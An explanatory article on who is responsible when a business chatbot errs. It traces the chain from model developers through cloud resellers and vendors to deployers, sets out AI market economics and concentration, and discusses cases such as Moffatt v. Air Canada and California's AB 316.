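# Who answers for a business chatbot: model developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users

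## How a business chatbot reaches its users

A business chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language, usually in a chat window on the company's website or in its app. Airlines, banks, shops and public offices run them, and some toys now contain one. Newer chatbots use a large language model, which is software that learns patterns from large amounts of text and generates new text in response to what it receives. Most of these businesses rent the model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, often through one or two other companies, rather than training their own. When a chatbot misstates a refund rule or gives a stranger access to someone's account, several companies may have contributed to the error, and people disagree about which of them should answer for it.

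This division of labour is fairly new. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, of 1966, matched keywords in the user's text to replies that Weizenbaum had written, and for decades most customer-service bots worked much the same way, with added menus. These bots were often useless, but they could produce only sentences that somebody had written. Machine learning, meanwhile, mostly happened inside single organisations. According to *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), that changed in stages. Public datasets came first, then methods for adapting an existing model to a new task, then APIs, the paid connections through which one company's software sends text to another company's model and receives its reply. OpenAI opened an API to its GPT-3 model in 2020, and the shift to outsourcing sped up after 2022. Businesses have recently begun to let chatbots act as well as talk. In April 2025 Salesforce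 (2025), a large seller of customer-service software, announced that Air India would use its AI agents to speed up one class of refund cases.

### The parties

The model developer trains the language model and sets its general behaviour. A cloud reseller, such as Amazon or Google, may host the model on its own computers and sell access to it. A chatbot vendor, such as Salesforce or the specialist firm Ada, builds a finished product around the model, with a chat window, a document search and controls for staff, and sells it to many businesses. The deployer is the business or public body that offers the chatbot to people under its own name, and the end user is the person who types the question. "Upstream" means nearer the developer and "downstream" means nearer the end user. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models, sells access to its own and other developers'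 models, and serves the public directly through its Gemini app.

A chatbot can affect people who never use it, such as a traveller whose seat it gives to somebody else. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study that Microsoft helped to fund, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call such a person the "recipient". Their other terms are easy to confuse with those in the EU's AI Act. They use "user" for the organisation that puts a system to use, which the Act calls the "deployer", and they use "deployer" for the firms between the model's developer and that organisation.

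### One message to an airline

A passenger of Tarn Air, a hypothetical mid-sized airline that bought its support chatbot from a vendor, opens the app and types, "You've cancelled my flight tomorrow. Can I get my money back?" Salesforce has published an unusually full account of how its software handles such a message. The example in that account is a tool that drafts replies for a credit-card company's staff, but Salesforce says all its generative AI products route messages the same way.

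Before the passenger's message reaches the model, the vendor's software puts a set of standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it. The vendor supplies templates with blanks for the company's name and the customer's details, and the airline fills them in, edits them or writes its own. A sample in Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey* instructs the model to ask about the problem without proposing a solution, and adds, "If you are unsure, say you will look into it." The passenger doesn't see the system prompt. The developer also has its own rules, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a chain of command in which platform rules and business instructions can both override what the user asks. These layers can conflict. For example, Tarn Air's marketing team might ask for generosity after a cancellation while the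 vendor's template forbids promises, and neither author may have read the other's text. The model also may not follow the system prompt.

Next the software looks for facts. No model's training includes Tarn Air's current refund policy, so the vendor's search tool finds passages in the airline's documents that are close in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt, along with details from the passenger's record. The vendor runs the search, but the airline controls the documents, so Salesforce tells its customers to keep their data current, accurate and complete. If Tarn Air leaves last year's policy in the document store, the model may accurately repeat outdated rules. The search may also pick the wrong passage. For instance, if the airline cancelled the flight, the search may return the rule for passengers who cancel their own bookings.

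Salesforce then describes two safeguards, both limited. One replaces names and card details with placeholders before the text leaves Salesforce's systems, but Salesforce has switched it off for agents, its term for bots that converse and act by themselves, so the passenger's name would be sent with the question. The other adds a further instruction telling the model not to answer without a basis in the data. Salesforce claims only that such instructions make bad output less likely.

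The assembled prompt now goes over the API to a model that the airline may know little about. Salesforce's *Supported Models* lists about forty models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A deployer can choose a different model for each agent, though Salesforce's *Configure Models in Agent Script* warns that some may not suit the agent or its tools. If the deployer doesn't choose, it gets a mix managed by Salesforce, which includes GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024. The list of options goes up to GPT-5.6, so a passenger may be talking to a much older model than the newest ones.

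If Tarn Air picks Claude, Anthropic's model, Amazon runs it on Bedrock, a service that rents out several developers' models. Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that generate the replies there, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. But developers retire old models, and Salesforce then reroutes requests to a replacement. Its documentation names Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind its Amazon-hosted option, but also lists Sonnet 4 among the models whose requests now go to Sonnet 4.6. On that description, an airline that chose the option and has changed nothing since would be getting its replies from a different model. Salesforce advises customers to test every part of an application when this happens because, as Hopkins and colleagues explain, a change upstream can break a product downstream, and the downstream company may be unable to restore the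 old behaviour with its own adjustments. Even without a change, the model can make up a refund rule.

The reply passes through filters on its way back to the passenger. In Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey*, the vendor's classifiers check it for violence, sexual content, profanity, hate and a category labelled "physical", then combine the results into a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A polite but false statement about refunds would presumably score close to 0. The score goes to the application that requested the reply, so its effect depends on how the vendor and the airline have set up that application. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also runs its own checks on traffic through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may suspend a customer that breaks its terms or doesn't answer its questions. A suspension would make the chatbot unavailable to all passengers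 at once.

So far the chatbot has only produced text, but a tool lets it act, for example by paying the refund. Tarn Air owns the payment system and can cap the amount or require a human to approve it. The code that connects the chatbot to that system may belong to the airline or the vendor. Reed and colleagues separate the choice of a goal, which stays with the human user, from the choice of means, which the user leaves to the AI. Leaving the means to the AI makes a tool risky because the steps the system takes can surprise everyone who built it. Neumann and Singh add that an agent may pick its tools while it runs, so the supply chain can differ from one message to the next.

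Southwest Airlines has deployed its assistant cautiously. The assistant, which runs on Salesforce's Agentforce, answers from a store of approved documents and links travellers who want to change a booking to the airline's website, according to Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026). It can ask for clarification at most twice before it brings in a human, and it passes safety and legal matters to staff immediately. Salesforce reports that the assistant resolves 45% of cases, over more than two million interactions. These figures come from the company that sells the product, and the same page reports a 900% rise in customer satisfaction without giving a baseline.

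An AI tool that can take actions can also cause harm, as happened at Meta in 2026. Meta's AI support tool helped people locked out of Instagram by sending them a link to reset their password. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* that the system failed to check that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account. Intruders requested and received reset links for other people's accounts, and 20,225 users had their accounts compromised. Two-factor authentication would have kept the intruders out. The attackers were the tool's end users, and the people they harmed had taken no part in the conversation. Meta told the attorney general of Maine that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug lay in a separate code path.

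After Tarn Air's passenger gets a reply, the contracts determine who keeps copies of the exchange. Salesforce keeps an audit trail with the prompt, the unfiltered reply, the toxicity scores and any feedback. By default, OpenAI keeps API traffic for up to 30 days to check for misuse, but Salesforce requires it to store nothing and in exchange monitors for abuse itself. AWS's *Data retention* states that, on Bedrock, Amazon keeps prompts and replies for the newest Claude models, Fable 5 to 5.2, for up to 30 days, that Amazon staff may review them, and that Anthropic does not receive them. This arrangement is recent. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* described a rule that required customers to let Anthropic receive the same data. Tarn Air's vendor, and perhaps Amazon, therefore holds the evidence of a wrong answer, while the only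 company able to retrain the model may never see it.

A chatbot can cause harm even if no single component fails. Neumann and Singh give the hypothetical example of an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels the case a mental-health crisis, and an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) writes a reply that fits the label, so a passing complaint becomes a formal report. Testing each component alone could miss this problem.

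### Other arrangements

Tarn Air, Southwest and Cebu Pacific bought their chatbots from vendors. Cebu Pacific's supplier is Ada, according to InsiderPH's *Cebu Pacific is 1st in Southeast Asia to launch full AI customer service*. Other airlines build more of the chatbot themselves. Air India's AI.g uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud and, by Microsoft's count, handles about 40,000 queries a day. Virgin Atlantic's concierge also carries the airline's brand and runs on OpenAI's technology, according to Globetrender's *Virgin Atlantic unveils OpenAI-powered travel concierge*. An airline can also reach users through a chatbot they already use. Since October 2026, travellers have been able to look up Southwest's flights and fares inside ChatGPT, Vasile (2026) reports in *Southwest Adds ChatGPT Plug-In*. OpenAI runs that conversation under its own name, and Southwest supplies the information.

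| Arrangement | Name the end user sees | Who runs the model | Who writes the standing instructions | Who holds records of the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serves users directly | Developer's | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Deployer builds on the API | Deployer's | Developer or cloud reseller | Deployer | Deployer, and often the developer or reseller for a limited time |
| Deployer buys from a vendor | Deployer's | Developer, reseller or vendor | Vendor and deployer | Vendor, with access for the deployer; sometimes the reseller |
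| Deployer runs an open-weight model | Deployer's | Deployer, on its own or rented computers | Deployer | Deployer |

Some businesses combine these routes. Southwest uses two, and Air India has both its own AI.g and Salesforce's agent. An open-weight model gives the deployer the most control, since the developer cannot withdraw or alter a copy the deployer has downloaded. But it does not make the whole chatbot transparent, because the software around an open model can stay closed, as Neumann and Singh point out. Salesforce offers a connector that lets a customer plug a self-hosted model into Salesforce's layers.

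### Four meanings of responsibility

Suppliers do not always mean the same thing by "responsible". OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its logs responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which is a duty to prevent violations. AWS tells customers that they are responsible for the content they generate with Bedrock. This probably means that customers must deal with the consequences of the content, not that they alone caused it, since they did not train the model. If a vendor holds the Bedrock account, the vendor is the "customer", and the airline's position depends on a different contract.

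Suppose Tarn Air's chatbot promises a passenger compensation that the airline stopped paying last year. Several parties' acts or omissions may have caused the error. Tarn Air left the old policy in its document store, the vendor's search tool retrieved that page instead of the newer one, and the developer's model stated the old rule without any sign of doubt. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which nobody can tell from the taste alone what each ingredient contributed.

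Being able to prevent a harm is different from having caused it. Prevention takes control over some part of the system and enough knowledge to use that control. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the view that coherent accountability requires the same party to have both at the same time, and then argue that AI supply chains separate them. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while the business knows its own use but may never hear about the weaknesses. In the Tarn Air case, the airline could easily have deleted one page if somebody there knew it still existed. The vendor could have made its search prefer newer documents for all its customers. The developer could perhaps have trained the model to point out contradictions between sources, at greater expense and with effects on millions of other conversations.

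Someone also has to explain what happened to the passenger, and possibly to a regulator or a court. Tarn Air will get the complaint because its name is on the chat window, but it needs the vendor's audit trail to find out which document the model received. It is harder to explain why the model then produced those words. An engineer can ask the model for its reasons and will get a plausible account, but Reed and colleagues warn that this account may have no connection with the truth.

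Someone who did none of the above can still have to pay, as insurers routinely do. Contracts can also move a loss up or down the chain after the fact, whoever caused it. According to Reed and colleagues, a business's legal responsibility for what its agents and machines do depends on whether it could foresee the risk and what precautions it took, and both are difficult to judge when the machine is a language model.

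Meta's letter to Maine may well be accurate about the cause. It did not change the other three matters, because Meta ran both the support tool and the account system and had nobody else to send its users to. At Tarn Air, the tool might come from the vendor, while the missing check was the airline's to provide. Each company could then truthfully say that its own part had worked as intended, and the passenger would still have lost money.

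## Where the money goes and how concentrated supply is

Tarn Air pays only the vendor for its chatbot, typically through a subscription or a fee per conversation. The vendor pays for the model based on how much text it sends and receives. If the vendor buys through a cloud reseller, the reseller keeps part of that payment and passes the rest to the developer. The developer spends much of its income on computers, which it often rents from the same cloud companies. These payments matter for responsibility because they limit what each company can afford to pay for a mistake, and because a large customer can demand more from a supplier than a small one.

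### The price of one conversation

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text the model reads or writes as a unit. A common English word is often one token and a rare one may be several, so 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words. Output costs more than input. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investor-research firm, gives the list price of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

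The passenger's question about a cancelled flight is only about 15 tokens long, but the vendor's software sends the system prompt, the policy passages and the booking details with it. Suppose the input totals 4,000 tokens and the reply is 200 tokens. The input costs 4,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.8 cents, and the output costs 200 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.2 cents, for a total of one cent. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends the earlier exchanges with every new message. If each exchange adds 250 tokens, a conversation of five exchanges uses 4,000 + 4,250 + 4,500 + 4,750 + 5,000 = 22,500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which cost 5.5 cents.

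In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude that they sold. Reuters calculated that figure from a confidential draft of Anthropic's share-offering documents, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report. Applying the same rate to the Tarn Air conversation gives this split:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the conversation | Reseller's share at 16% | Left for Anthropic |
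|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 5.5 cents | 0.9 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 11 cents | 1.8 cents | 9.2 cents |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | 27.5 cents | 4.4 cents | 23.1 cents |

A real bill could be lower, since Anthropic discounts repeated text such as a system prompt. It could be higher if the chatbot acts as an agent, because looking up the booking, checking the rule and paying the refund may each take a separate call to the model.

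At the Sonnet price, two million such conversations would cost $110,000, of which Anthropic would receive about $92,000, or 4.6 cents per conversation. If one conversation in 10,000 ended in a mistaken $400 refund, the average loss would be 4 cents per conversation, nearly as much as Anthropic receives. A developer that had to cover such losses would need to raise its prices a lot or limit its liability by contract. The airline could probably afford 4 cents more per conversation easily if each one saves it a phone call that costs several dollars.

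### Anthropic's accounts

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, which required it to disclose its finances (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. About $13.1 billion of that, or 80%, came from businesses paying usage fees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). An amended filing a week later reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

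Customer-service chatbots account for an unknown share of these fees. Kahn mentions coding and accounting among the uses. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and some investors guess they were the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*). Nobody has confirmed the guess. Sacra reports that no customer exceeded 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though the five largest together made up about a quarter.

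Tarn Air would be a minor customer for Anthropic. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them brought more than $10 million. Tarn Air's $110,000 would put it near the bottom of the 11,900. If the vendor holds the account, the airline isn't Anthropic's customer at all. The vendor combines the spending of many deployers, so it has a better chance of getting Anthropic's attention when something goes wrong.

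Anthropic also has a financial reason to be lenient with its customers. According to Sacra, it estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue, and stricter enforcement would cost it some of that money.

Cloud companies' marketplaces have become a main sales channel for Anthropic, supplying 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Their share was 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Cloud sales grew from about $4.5 million in 2023, when Anthropic's total revenue was only $41 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

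Amazon and Google earned about $351 million in fees on those sales in 2025. They also collect the customers' payments, and at the end of that year they were reportedly collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how much computing capacity they give it and how hard they promote its models.

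Much of the rest of the money goes to computing. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of developing new models, in the third quarter of 2026, by Sacra's figures. That is 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Answering customers' requests is much cheaper, at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year by Kahn's account, or about 15 cents per dollar. So most of Tarn Air's 5.5 cents pays for things other than running the model on its passengers' questions.

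The same cloud companies receive a large share of this spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft in the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. EconoTimes reports that Amazon had also invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, and that Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares. So when an airline's vendor buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon can profit as a reseller, a supplier of computers and an investor.

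### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had not published its accounts when Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported on audited documents that the newsletter had seen and the Financial Times had verified. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's, and $303 million of it came from Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* estimates that half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, including about 81% of the cost of serving customers.

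In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay its cloud partner, Microsoft, 20% of its total revenue through 2032, according to Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*. Anthropic's 16% applied only to sales made through a cloud company, and averaged less than 8% of its total revenue. Sacra reports that OpenAI has since negotiated a cap on the total and an end to the payments in 2030, while Microsoft may resell OpenAI's models until 2032.

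OpenAI spent $8.4 billion running its models in 2025, or about 64 cents per dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent 15 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and because OpenAI has a very large free service, whose users add to its computing bill.

Google trains Gemini, runs it on its own chips in its own data centres and sells it through its own cloud, so a payment that would pass between three companies in Anthropic's case stays inside one. This at least leaves a deployer with fewer firms that can blame each other.

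### Who counts as the seller

OpenAI and Anthropic record cloud sales differently, which makes their revenues hard to compare. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $16. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $16 of expenses. If Anthropic used the method OpenAI uses for some of its sales through partners, it would record $84 of revenue and no expense, and its profit would be the same.

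The choice depends on whether the "principal" in the sale is the developer or the cloud company, with the developer as its supplier. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the test is who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. She added that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service.

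OpenAI has told investors and staff that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June Reuters report that 龙 recounts. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the other method would lower its revenue by only 6–10%. Removing the $351 million in fees from 2025 revenue would have cut it by 7.7%, which is within that range. Both claims can be right, because 6–10% of the $65 billion annual rate that Axios cites is $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. The change would close only a small part of the gap with OpenAI, whose annual rate was $40 billion.

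This accounting question resembles the question of who should answer for a chatbot, but it concerns only the sale of access to a model. It does not settle who owes a passenger compensation for a wrong answer about refunds. Anthropic's position is also a little awkward on Bedrock, where Amazon operates the machines. Anthropic presumably bases its claim to deliver the service there on having made the model and set its price. Still, a developer that tells investors it is responsible for delivery may find it harder to persuade a court that it only supplied a component.

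### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each company's market share, in percent, and add the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Five equal companies would give 2,000, and a monopoly would give 10,000. Squaring the shares makes large companies count for much more than small ones.

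Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that the concentration index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from just over two equal-sized companies to just under five. The decline came entirely from OpenAI, whose estimated share dropped from 65% to 34%. That drop alone took 3,069 points (65² − 34²) off the index, but other companies' growth added some back, so the total fall was 2,472. The share of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rose from zero to 13% in 18 months.

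Du also found that token prices fell about 600-fold, from $60 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Du used 62 past prices collected by hand, a database of 3,237 models kept by the research group Epoch AI, and current prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. The price comparison covers a different period and different models from the concentration figures. The newer model is also far better, so in one sense the price of a given quality of output has fallen even further.

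A customer who needs a strong model has gained less. Du fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to prices in each of three tiers. The fitted curve halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. For the most expensive models, it explained only 3% of the variation in prices, so there was no clear downward trend. Even for cheap models, it explained only 19%. The tiers are also somewhat unreliable, because Du's definitions place GPT-4 among the expensive models, but the paper's example of falling mid-tier prices starts with GPT-4 at $30.

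The market shares are less certain than the prices, because Du had no data on how much each company sold and estimated the shares from proxies. Du describes the market as "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. US competition agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines, and by that standard the market remains highly concentrated. The four largest companies held 81% of it, down from about 95%.

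Anthropic's accounts give more direct evidence of competition on price because they show what customers paid. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its revenue still grew by 47% over that period. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that competition regulators have less reason to hurry. This seems too optimistic to me, because four companies hold four-fifths of sales and lower prices do not by themselves give a small customer better contract terms or more information about faults.

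### What the index leaves out

An index of developers' shares doesn't reflect that some developers have much less power over their customers than others. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so its customers can run their own copies or buy from other companies that host the same models. Sacra notes that the American hosting company Fireworks offers Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that Cursor built one of its own models on an earlier Kimi. For customers willing to use open-weight models, supply is less concentrated than the index suggests.

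The index also leaves out the ties between developers and cloud companies, which make supply more concentrated than it looks. It counts Anthropic and Google as separate competitors, but Google invests in Anthropic, rents computers to it and sells its models. Starting a rival at the same scale would be very expensive. Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure come to about $895 billion. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), its share offering in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion. That would cover less than a tenth of the commitments.

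Deployers deal with the same few companies when they choose a model. Two of the five developers on Salesforce's menu, Amazon and Google, also resell models through their clouds. If Tarn Air's vendor buys Claude through Google's cloud and then switches to Gemini, it changes developers, but Google still hosts the model and collects the payment.

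## The case for holding the business that runs the chatbot responsible

Tarn Air's passenger sees none of these payments and has probably never heard of the vendor. To the passenger, Tarn Air answered the question. People who want to hold deployers responsible for their chatbots start from this fact. The airline chose to speak to its customers through a chatbot and saves on staff by doing so. If an agency worker at the check-in desk misquoted a refund rule, nobody would send the passenger to complain to the agency, and people who hold this view think the same should apply to a rented language model.

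Supporters often argue that businesses that profit from chatbots should answer for them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes a letter in which the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a campaign group, argued that those who "reap the benefits of AI" must also accept its risks. In *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the same committee complained that a company saves money when it replaces a person with a chatbot, while its customers lose time on problems that a person could fix in five minutes.

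Courts and legislatures have mostly dealt with whether a customer can get redress from the deployer. Whether the deployer can then recover the money from its suppliers depends largely on its contracts.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case concerns a bereavement fare, the discount that Air Canada gives after a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out claims made after the trip.

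Moffatt booked the outbound flight for $794.98 and, a few days later, the return for $845.38 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). An employee said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the discount on November 17, and the airline refused it. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

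Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, without a lawyer and without naming a legal theory. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which covers losses that people suffer by relying on a careless false statement. It has five elements:

| What Moffatt had to show | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
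| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service and Moffatt was the customer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own webpage contradicted it |
| The airline made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not |
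| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

The negligence finding is the least well supported of these. The decision does not discuss how Air Canada had tested or maintained its chatbot. Rivers reasoned mainly that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. That comes close to treating the wrong answer as proof of carelessness. The law firm DLA Piper reads the case similarly in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), suggesting that courts may be moving towards holding companies "strictly liable" in effect, meaning liable without proof of fault, for what chatbots on their own websites tell people.

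Air Canada mainly argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but it gave no reason. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on it. The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's paraphrase, though many later accounts present it as Air Canada's own words, including a BBC article that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in 2025. The airline's actual argument was in some ways stranger, since it would also free a company from responsibility for what its human staff tell customers.

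The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff, but that defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

Rivers put the price of the two tickets at $1,630.36, calculated that they should have cost $979.48 with taxes and charges, and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. Moffatt probably should have received slightly more, because the fares Rivers listed add up to $1,640.36.

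### How far the ruling reaches

A small-claims decision like this one binds no other court. *What does the Air Canada's chatbot case tell us about AI liability?*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, remarked that whoever eventually writes the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't do so in small claims court. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow.

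The ruling is also weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Somebody may well have written the misleading reply in advance. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools. No vendor or model developer appears in the decision, so Rivers never had to decide whether the deployer or a supplier was responsible.

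Supporters of this view can point out that Moffatt won without learning who had built the chatbot. If the claim had required proof of which company's component failed, few people would have pursued it for $650.

A higher court reached a similar result in Germany on May 12, 2026. The website chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, falsely told visitors that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claims. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper adds that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and that it didn't matter what data the chatbot had used.

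According to the text of the ruling, available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, Aesthetify's website had never described the directors as specialists, but it had advertised that other current or former doctors there held specialist titles. The chatbot may have applied those titles to the directors. If so, the court held the company responsible for an error that appeared nowhere in its own text, which goes further than *Moffatt*. The ruling may still be overturned, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final as of June.

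Another German court ruled against Google in June 2026 over the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the court rejected the defences that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. They welcome the decision as the kind of accountability people need. The ruling is less helpful for dividing responsibility between developers and deployers, because Google is both.

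DLA Piper had found no comparable American decision by mid-June 2026, although many related lawsuits were under way.

### Misrepresentation, authority and consumer law

A customer can hold a deployer to its chatbot's words in several ways, which don't all protect the same people. A misrepresentation claim treats statements made through the company's channel as the company's own. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an invented policy given through a company's own support channel carries the same authority as a real one, both for the customer and for a court that later reviews it.

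But a misrepresentation claim requires a loss from relying on the statement. Suppose Tarn Air's chatbot made a passenger an outdated promise of $300 in compensation. If the passenger turned down another airline's offer because of that promise, they have a loss to recover. If they only asked for the money and didn't get it, they are no worse off than if the chatbot had told the truth, and the claim probably fails.

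The passenger might then argue that the chatbot's promise bound the airline. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, someone who had no actual permission to make a deal can still bind a company (the principal) if the company's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the person had it. A shop that puts someone behind the till can't easily refuse to honour an ordinary sale by saying it had privately told that person not to sell anything. Tarn Air put the chatbot in its app under its own name and invited passengers to ask it about refunds, so a passenger could reasonably believe a promise of $300, though not a promise of free flights for life.

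A chatbot is hard to treat as an agent because, in this branch of law, an agent is normally a person or a company. Air Canada touched on this issue when it referred to "agents, servants, or representatives", but Rivers did not decide the case on it. A court could avoid the problem by treating the chatbot as a means of communication, like a letter or a price tag, so that its promise is the airline's promise. The customer would still need to show that the exchange formed a contract or changed an existing one.

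Consumer law on misleading commercial practices works differently again. The claimant in the Aesthetify case was an association, not a patient who had chosen the clinic because of a false title, and it sought an order under Germany's Unfair Competition Act to stop the false claims. Such an order suits errors that reach many customers but cost each of them little. A case of this kind doesn't compensate anyone who has already lost money.

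### California's statutes

AB 316, which the California legislature passed in 2025, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or company shares the fault.

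So Tarn Air could not argue in a Californian court that the chatbot had acted on its own, but it could argue that the vendor's search tool had fetched the wrong policy. The clause on shared fault was a late addition. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, had objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system worked, and amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available.

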